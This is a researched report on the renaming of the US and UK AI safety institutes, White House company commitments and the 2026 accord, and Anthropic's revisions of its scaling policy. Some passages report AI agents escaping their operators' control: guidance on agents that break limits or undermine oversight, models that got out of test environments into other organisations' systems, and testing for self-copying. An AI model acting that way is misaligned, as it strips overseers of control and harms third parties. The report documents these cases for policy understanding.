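### The American renaming of June 2025

At the start of Trump's second term, the institute seemed unlikely to survive. Kelly left in February 2025, and the administration excluded the institute from that month's AI summit in Paris. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft press release announcing that the institute would get a new name but keep largely the same responsibilities.

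On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft had kept the word "Safety", so officials seem to have decided on the duties and the name separately.

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining in a statement quoted by Nextgov that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the duties he assigned the institute resembled its earlier ones. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and help other agencies evaluate AI. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in government for such testing, a role Biden had given it in a national security memorandum in October 2024.

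Lutnick gave the institute the new job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is trade policy and has little to do with testing. Authenticating content, which had been prominent in Kelly's plans, was no longer among the priorities.

NIST had already begun to change the language in its agreement with members of the institute's consortium. It had founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, to help with testing methods and guidance. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new members' agreement left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

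The consortium also lost "Safety" from its name. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* called it the NIST AI Consortium in November 2026, while ExecutiveGov had used "NIST SI Consortium" a few weeks earlier. One of its groups works on monitoring and containing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which is very close to what researchers had meant by AI safety.

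### The British renaming of February 2025

The UK institute changed its name four months before the American one. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It was the third change of name in less than two years, counting from the original taskforce.

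Kyle's department was more explicit about the narrowing than Lutnick would be. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, criticised the exclusion of bias. The exclusion was a loss, because the safety institute had done some work on bias. In February 2024, for example, it had reported that a language model gave a teenager different career advice depending on how wealthy the parents were.

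However, the institute continued to study other effects on society. In 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues measured how far conversations with chatbots could shift the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. That December the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which included survey results on people who turn to AI for emotional support, a subject that is hard to classify as national security.

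Labour kept funding the UK institute, although a Conservative prime minister had championed it and Labour could have closed it without passing a law. Labour also gave it new work, including a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control. This is good evidence of durability, but the US institute faced a harder test because Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy, while Labour had campaigned for stricter rules on the largest AI developers.

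### Money, staff and the missing statute

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both sums are small for an office expected to keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

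The UK institute has far more money and staff than its American counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The two comparisons start from different American totals, but both imply that the UK institute gets $80 million to $90 million a year, which fits the institute's own figure of £66 million. By Transformer's count, the UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

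In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted the US institute to concentrate on standards, which he said NIST is really good at, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was calling for experts to come into government for tours of duty to test models. He told Congress that month that the institute could use more money, because people with the skills to test advanced models can easily earn more in private companies.

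Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to establish the institute in law, arguing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

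Obernolte thought the amount was too small and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that a procedural rule also limited what the committee could authorise. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The statute would protect the institute better against closure than against a small budget.

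### Five companies and three directors

The US institute had its widest access to models in the spring of 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. The institute now had agreements with five leading developers, but its regular budget was the same as when it had two.

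The institute lost two directors at the same time as this was happening. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises Washington Post reporting that officials removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July.

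The reasons for Fall's departure are less clear. In a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to explain reports that the White House had ousted both men (Khanna, 2026). But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

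Having an interim director does not necessarily mean an institute is in decline. The UK institute appointed one too, in September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The difference is that the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach the prime minister directly.

In Washington the institute had much less influence. The institute's staff appear to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days before the administration restricted them in June 2026, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Senior White House officials and the Treasury secretary had more influence on it. The following month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws. The Commerce Department took part but the institute did not,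 according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026, after Trump signed Order 14409, which included a classified testing framework, White House officials told the institute to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources and syndicated in Hindustan Times. The officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, also had the institute take down its May announcement of the new company agreements. The institute continued testing models internally. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

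The objections came from both parties and from industry. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter of 26 June to let publication continue as far as possible (Budd (2026)). He argued that public findings help other researchers and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models. OpenAI wanted the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Its support may have been self-interested, since a company that has to deal with government testers may well prefer a civilian office it knows to an intelligence agency.

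The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, NIST and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. But evaluations had become rarer and covered less. The AI Action Plan had told the institute to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Khanna complained that the latest reports no longer included such findings, and the key findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) are indeed about general capabilities, cyber skills and safeguards.

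The June order looks less like a turning point when the published evaluations are viewed over a longer period. The UK institute published much more than its column shows.

| Year | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, jointly with the UK | The same two models; five unnamed models in May |
| 2025 | DeepSeek models; Kimi K2 Thinking | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with combined results from many models |
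| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3, jointly with the UK | Kimi K3, jointly with the US; cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |

After 2024, the US institute's public evaluations were all of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison. By May 2026 it had published about five such reports and, by its own count, completed more than 40 evaluations. It had therefore stopped publishing reports on American models well before the White House intervened, and even before it was renamed.

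One charitable explanation is that the institute needs no developer's permission to publish results on Chinese companies' models, because anyone can download and test their weights. Reporting on a rival country's models is also politically easier. The UK institute (UK AISI) also publishes results under its own name for models anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and planned the same tests for Kimi K3.

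OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none from the US institute, according to Transformer. The US institute may still have found some, since part of its testing may be classified and companies choose what to publish. Earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI did credit the US institute with finding two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and said it had fixed them within one business day.

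### What a joint evaluation involves

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of the testing both institutes still do. The testers asked the model to build working attacks from the 41 known flaws in ExploitBench, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But it never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

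The institutes also put Kimi K3 into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A successful attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies to small, weakly protected organisations. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

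The institutes published these results a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to release the weights for download. They described the results as preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill was based on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the results gave people some independent evidence in time to help them decide whether to worry about the model.

### The second American renaming

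The institute changed its name a second time after Trump signed his "super intelligence" order on 29 September 2026. The text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* is about vocabulary and contains no new duties for the institute. By mid-October the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

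Its first major publication under that name was about AI agents that escape their operators' control. On 16 October the institute, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security, and should assess the risks before training starts.

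The institute had been interested in this problem for some time. In January 2026, it asked about models that pursue the wrong objectives even when nobody is attacking them, in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. In 2023, people associated this sort of worry with the word "safety", and the institute kept working on it under two names that did not include the word.

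The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on 8 November that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

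The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, and no altered findings are known. However, White House officials had already removed a director and stopped reports that year without any formal reporting line, so the critics' fear is plausible.

### The international network

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce secretary, announced an international network of safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, held their first meeting in San Francisco that November. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had institutes by the end of 2024, and France, India and Australia have since founded or announced theirs. The members have run joint tests, including tests of models in several languages. Safeguards built mainly for English may be weaker in other languages.

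In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name fairly accurately described what the members had been doing. It also allowed the United States to belong without having its officials in a network with "safety" in its name. Early in 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on evaluating AI, which NIST announced on its website.

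Most of the other national institutes, including those of Japan, Canada and South Korea, kept "safety" in their names. Only Britain and the United States, which founded their institutes in 2023, had dropped it, which suggests that they did so more because of domestic politics than because of any change in the science.

### Was it the same work under a safer name?

In June 2025, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the US institute's "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte, another supporter, also saw many of the same functions under both presidents. Carson had an interest in sounding pleased, since his group wanted Congress to fund the institute, but the later record on testing mostly supports them. The institute kept its two original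 partners and added three, and its TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

Others see a narrowing from broad harms to national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The institutes' stated remits support this view. The UK government explicitly excluded bias, and Lutnick's list of priorities omitted content authentication.

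Both views are partly right, because they concern different kinds of work. The US and UK institutes both kept testing for dangerous capabilities after they were renamed. They cut back work on bias and synthetic content, which had always been a smaller part of what they did and was not included in the joint evaluations of 2024. The changes therefore made little difference to people who in 2023 mainly feared engineered pathogens or uncontrollable agents, but those who mainly feared discrimination lost one of the few government bodies testing advanced models for it.

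The timing also suggests that the new names were not the cause. The US institute turned towards national security in 2024, stopped publishing separate reports on American models after December 2024, and was ordered in June 2026 to halt publication. None of these changes coincided with a renaming. The largest losses came from decisions about who could read the findings and who ran the office, which the White House could have made just as easily if the office had still been called the "AI Safety Institute".

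As of the end of 2025, both institutes count as renamed and still functioning, with diluted remits. The same classification applies to the UK institute in December 2026. By then, the US institute had continued testing and extended it to more companies, but its publication had been diluted further and its independence from the White House was in doubt.

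## Company commitments made to the White House

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their new models. This was one of eight commitments in the White House's three-page *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A government institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute thirteen months after the promise.

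President Trump had no power to revoke these promises, but no federal official appears to have asked about them after January 2025, and at least one company removed them from its website. In September 2026 Trump collected a new set of promises from six companies, five of which had signed the earlier set.

### What the companies promised, and for how long

The companies committed themselves to:

1. test new models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts
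2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and from insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop ways for users to tell whether a recording or image is AI-generated
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
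8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The testing commitment is the most detailed. Companies were to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical equipment or copy themselves, and whether they were biased. Other commitments are so loose that a company could hardly break them. For example, a company had to mark the output only of systems it introduced after developing a watermark or similar method, and the text set no deadline for developing one.

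The model-specific commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so they covered none of the companies' existing products. Eight more companies signed on 12 September, few of which were likely to overtake GPT-4. For that round, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

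The document has no end date, but the companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Such regulations seemed close at the time. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported that senators would meet the heads of the biggest AI developers behind closed doors the day after the second signing, as part of a flurry of legislative work. Congress has not yet passed such regulations, so the commitments still apply on their own terms. However, the clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that European or Californian rules have already released it.

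### How a promise lapses without being revoked

A voluntary commitment can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, whereas a law has to be repealed and an order revoked. The 2023 text sets no deadlines, requires no progress reports to the government and assigns no official to check compliance. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which was about the only enforcement. Once the reminders stop, a company can stop reporting, then reassign the responsible staff, and eventually drop the practice without having to announce that it has broken its commitment.

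The companies did not abandon the commitments as soon as Trump took office. In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked signatories what they had done about each one. Amazon replied by email on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump revoked Order 14110. Schrantz (2025) wrote in *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* that the company was still investing in safety "in line with those commitments", and mentioned testing, industry partnerships and invisible watermarks in its image and video models.

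Google replied on 17 January, addressing each commitment in turn, but some of its evidence was only loosely related to the promises. Under information sharing, for instance, it listed its contribution to the National AI Research Resource, which is useful to academics, but governments cannot learn from it which dangerous abilities Google has found in its models.

The watchdog group The Midas Project discovered that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its transparency pages without notice by early March 2025. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* notes that another promise from the Biden years, on AI-generated sexual images, stayed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias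 And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Anthropic's later conduct mostly supports Clark. In July 2026 it still described outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws, detailed reports on new models and research on discrimination. But when it listed the pledges behind its testing, security and reporting, it named the G7 code of conduct and the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, not those made to the White House.

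For the companies as a group, the commitments count as formally in force but diluted as of the end of 2025. Many of the practices continued, at least at the larger companies, but the government no longer tracked whether companies were keeping these commitments.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, have made the most thorough check so far. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text, and scored every company on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it met the indicator. It got zero if its documents fell short or the researchers found no relevant ones. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that companies controlled their own scores.

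Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. They call this substantial agreement, but two people deciding each point by coin flip would agree on about 240. The whole team discussed the scores on which the two disagreed and settled on final ones.

| Company | Signed | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
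| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability | September 2023 | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

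The average score varies between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The October 2025 conference version, the source of the table, gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results. The first public version gives 52.3 percent. These differences amount to fewer than ten of the 480 scores and change nothing important.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The earlier group had slightly more time to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues think the main reason is that the commitments suited those companies' businesses better. That seems right, since a promise to guard model weights matters little to a firm that mostly builds on other companies' models. Inflection, the only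 one of the first seven outside the top six, had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

The commitment on model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and is a good example of how a score arises. The White House text asks companies to:

- keep unreleased weights in a secure environment
- limit access to people whose jobs require it
- run a programme to detect insider threats

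Each of these became an indicator worth one point. OpenAI received two points because it had stated publicly that it kept a secure research environment for its models and controlled who could get in. It had not published enough about detecting insider threats to earn the third, so it scored 67 percent on this commitment.

Microsoft also received two points, for the same practices as OpenAI. Anthropic received two as well, and was the only company to report an insider-risk programme. Eleven companies received none, which leaves one point each for Google and Amazon. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 percent. (The results section of the conference paper gives 22.9 percent, but that figure does not fit these counts.)

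### What the scores can and cannot tell

A zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it did not publish what it had done. Companies promised to publish only reports on important new models, including an account of their testing and safety procedures. A company could keep its other promises without telling anyone. For model weights, silence may even be good security practice, because a description of the defences could help a thief. The 11 zeros therefore do not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

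Failing to publish information is much closer to a breach when the company had promised to publish it. OpenAI had the top score but got no point for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

The rubric is also stricter than the promise in at least one place. A company could fulfil the commitment on outside reporting either by offering prizes for finding weaknesses or by adding its AI systems to an existing reward scheme. Wang and colleagues scored these as separate indicators, so a company that did only one could get only half marks. The average score on this commitment was 34 percent, but eight of the 16 companies earned at least one of the two points.

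Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies got full marks for labelling generated sound and images even though they made no models that produce either. Excluding them from that commitment would lower the overall average to about 50 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

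At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed their own agreements in May 2026, after President Biden, who had obtained the commitments, had left office. They would presumably get the point now.

### Did the commitments change what companies did?

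MIT Technology Review looked into the commitments before Wang and colleagues did. In July 2024, for the first anniversary, it questioned the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found less evidence of progress on information sharing, rewards for outsiders and public reporting than on testing and watermarking.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, covered the companies' programmes in more detail. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the laboratories, pointed out that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy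 themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments because, as worded, they required little. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for rewards. OpenAI may have widened its scheme in the second half of 2024, or the rubric may have allowed credit for something Stein-Perlman considered inadequate.

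None of these checks can show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues measured conduct once, at the end of 2024. They had no comparable scores from before July 2023, and they did not score similar companies that had not signed. Some of what they counted would almost certainly have happened anyway. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any company selling a product has a reason to do.

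The Frontier Model Forum is a more likely example of the commitments changing what companies did. The commitments asked companies to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month. The companies may have planned the forum and the commitments together, so it is unclear how much the White House contributed. As an easy remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed that each company report after six months on what it had done about every commitment, and in particular on what it had changed.

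### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Eleven earlier signatories are not on the list, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own advanced models.

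The accord runs to two pages and describes four layers of control:

- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The areas named include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that models do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team:** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
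- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** This person or firm assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent board members:** The committee receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In 2023 the signatories had thought of hacking mainly as something people might do with a model's help.

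| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies in three rounds | 6 companies |
| Outside check | Experts test the models | Auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Responsible within the company | Nobody named | Internal team and board committee |
| Information for governments | Companies work towards sharing it | Not among the four layers |
| Public reports on new models | Yes | Not among the four layers |
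| Protection of weights | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes, for sound and images | Not among the four layers |
| Bias and privacy | Research | Not among the four layers |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No end date |
| Government monitoring | None specified | None specified |

The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because a named team and part of the board must now answer for a company's promises. In 2023 nobody inside a company had to. An auditor who examines the controls may also notice problems that a test of one model would miss, such as a monitoring system that staff have switched off.

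But the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and two companies' audits need not be comparable. Anyone who tried to repeat Wang and colleagues' study for the accord would probably have even less information to work with.

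The two presidents also had different expectations about whether laws would follow. In 2023 the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and wrote that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The extracts from the 2026 text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump described the accord as morally binding.

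It may bind the companies a little more than that. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that companies face the usual risk of deception claims, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a listed company if its departure from its promise materially misled investors. The four layers could also spread to companies that never signed, through purchasing contracts, insurance terms or courts' ideas of reasonable care. The 2023 commitments carried the same risks and could have spread in the same ways, but they still faded.

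The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage companies from promising anything specific. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. The firm expected the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test and monitor their models. If the firm is right, congressional committees may take up the questions that the White House stopped asking in 2025.

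On 4 October, within days of the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force met the six signatory companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable with them, CNA reported, citing a White House statement.

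By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards were to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The White House published these dates four weeks before the first deadline. The schedule included no date for sharing an auditor's findings with the government or the public.

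## Safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves

All six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 already had safety policies of their own. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. These policies are more specific than anything the companies promised the White House, because each states in advance which test results would make the company act.

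Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. In February 2026 it dropped the best-known part, a pledge to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI revised its policy in 2025 and was rewriting it again in August 2026. Later in 2026 both companies nevertheless held back models or delayed training.

### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a company sets a threshold for each dangerous capability and commits to a response, such as stronger safeguards, if tests show that a model has reached it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company cannot test this directly, so it asks volunteers to plan parts of the process, some with the model and some with only the internet, and compares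 their plans.

In a trial of this kind before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. These included classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security around the model's weights.

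This is the clearest case of a 2023 policy changing how a company launched a product. Much depended on the company's judgement, since Anthropic designed the trial, interpreted the result and decided which protections were sufficient.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) focused on catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. For each level, the policy required Anthropic to have certain security and deployment measures in place.

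In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for company safety policies, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. It called this perhaps the most notable part of its policy. From the start, however, the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

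Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic relaxed much of the testing. It raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that fixed tests quickly became outdated.

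Anthropic also disclosed several small lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing margin partly by relaxing the requirements.

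In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had made an exception only for insiders working for highly sophisticated states. The company said that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one.

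Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, objected to the timing. Anthropic made the change on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4 under that standard. The company's reasoning may have been sound, but a standard is a much less useful constraint if the company can lower it just before it has to meet it. At the end of 2025, the policy was still in force and Anthropic was still testing its models. The pledge to pause remained intact, but several details had been weakened.

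### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures the company will carry out whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The second group contains the strongest safeguards, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

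Anthropic justified the change by describing a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint does little good unless others show restraint too. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

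The company still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

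These conditions are hard to meet. The first requires Anthropic to know what its rivals are about to build, and the second fails if even one competitor is careless. A company could therefore follow this version fully for years without having to stop.

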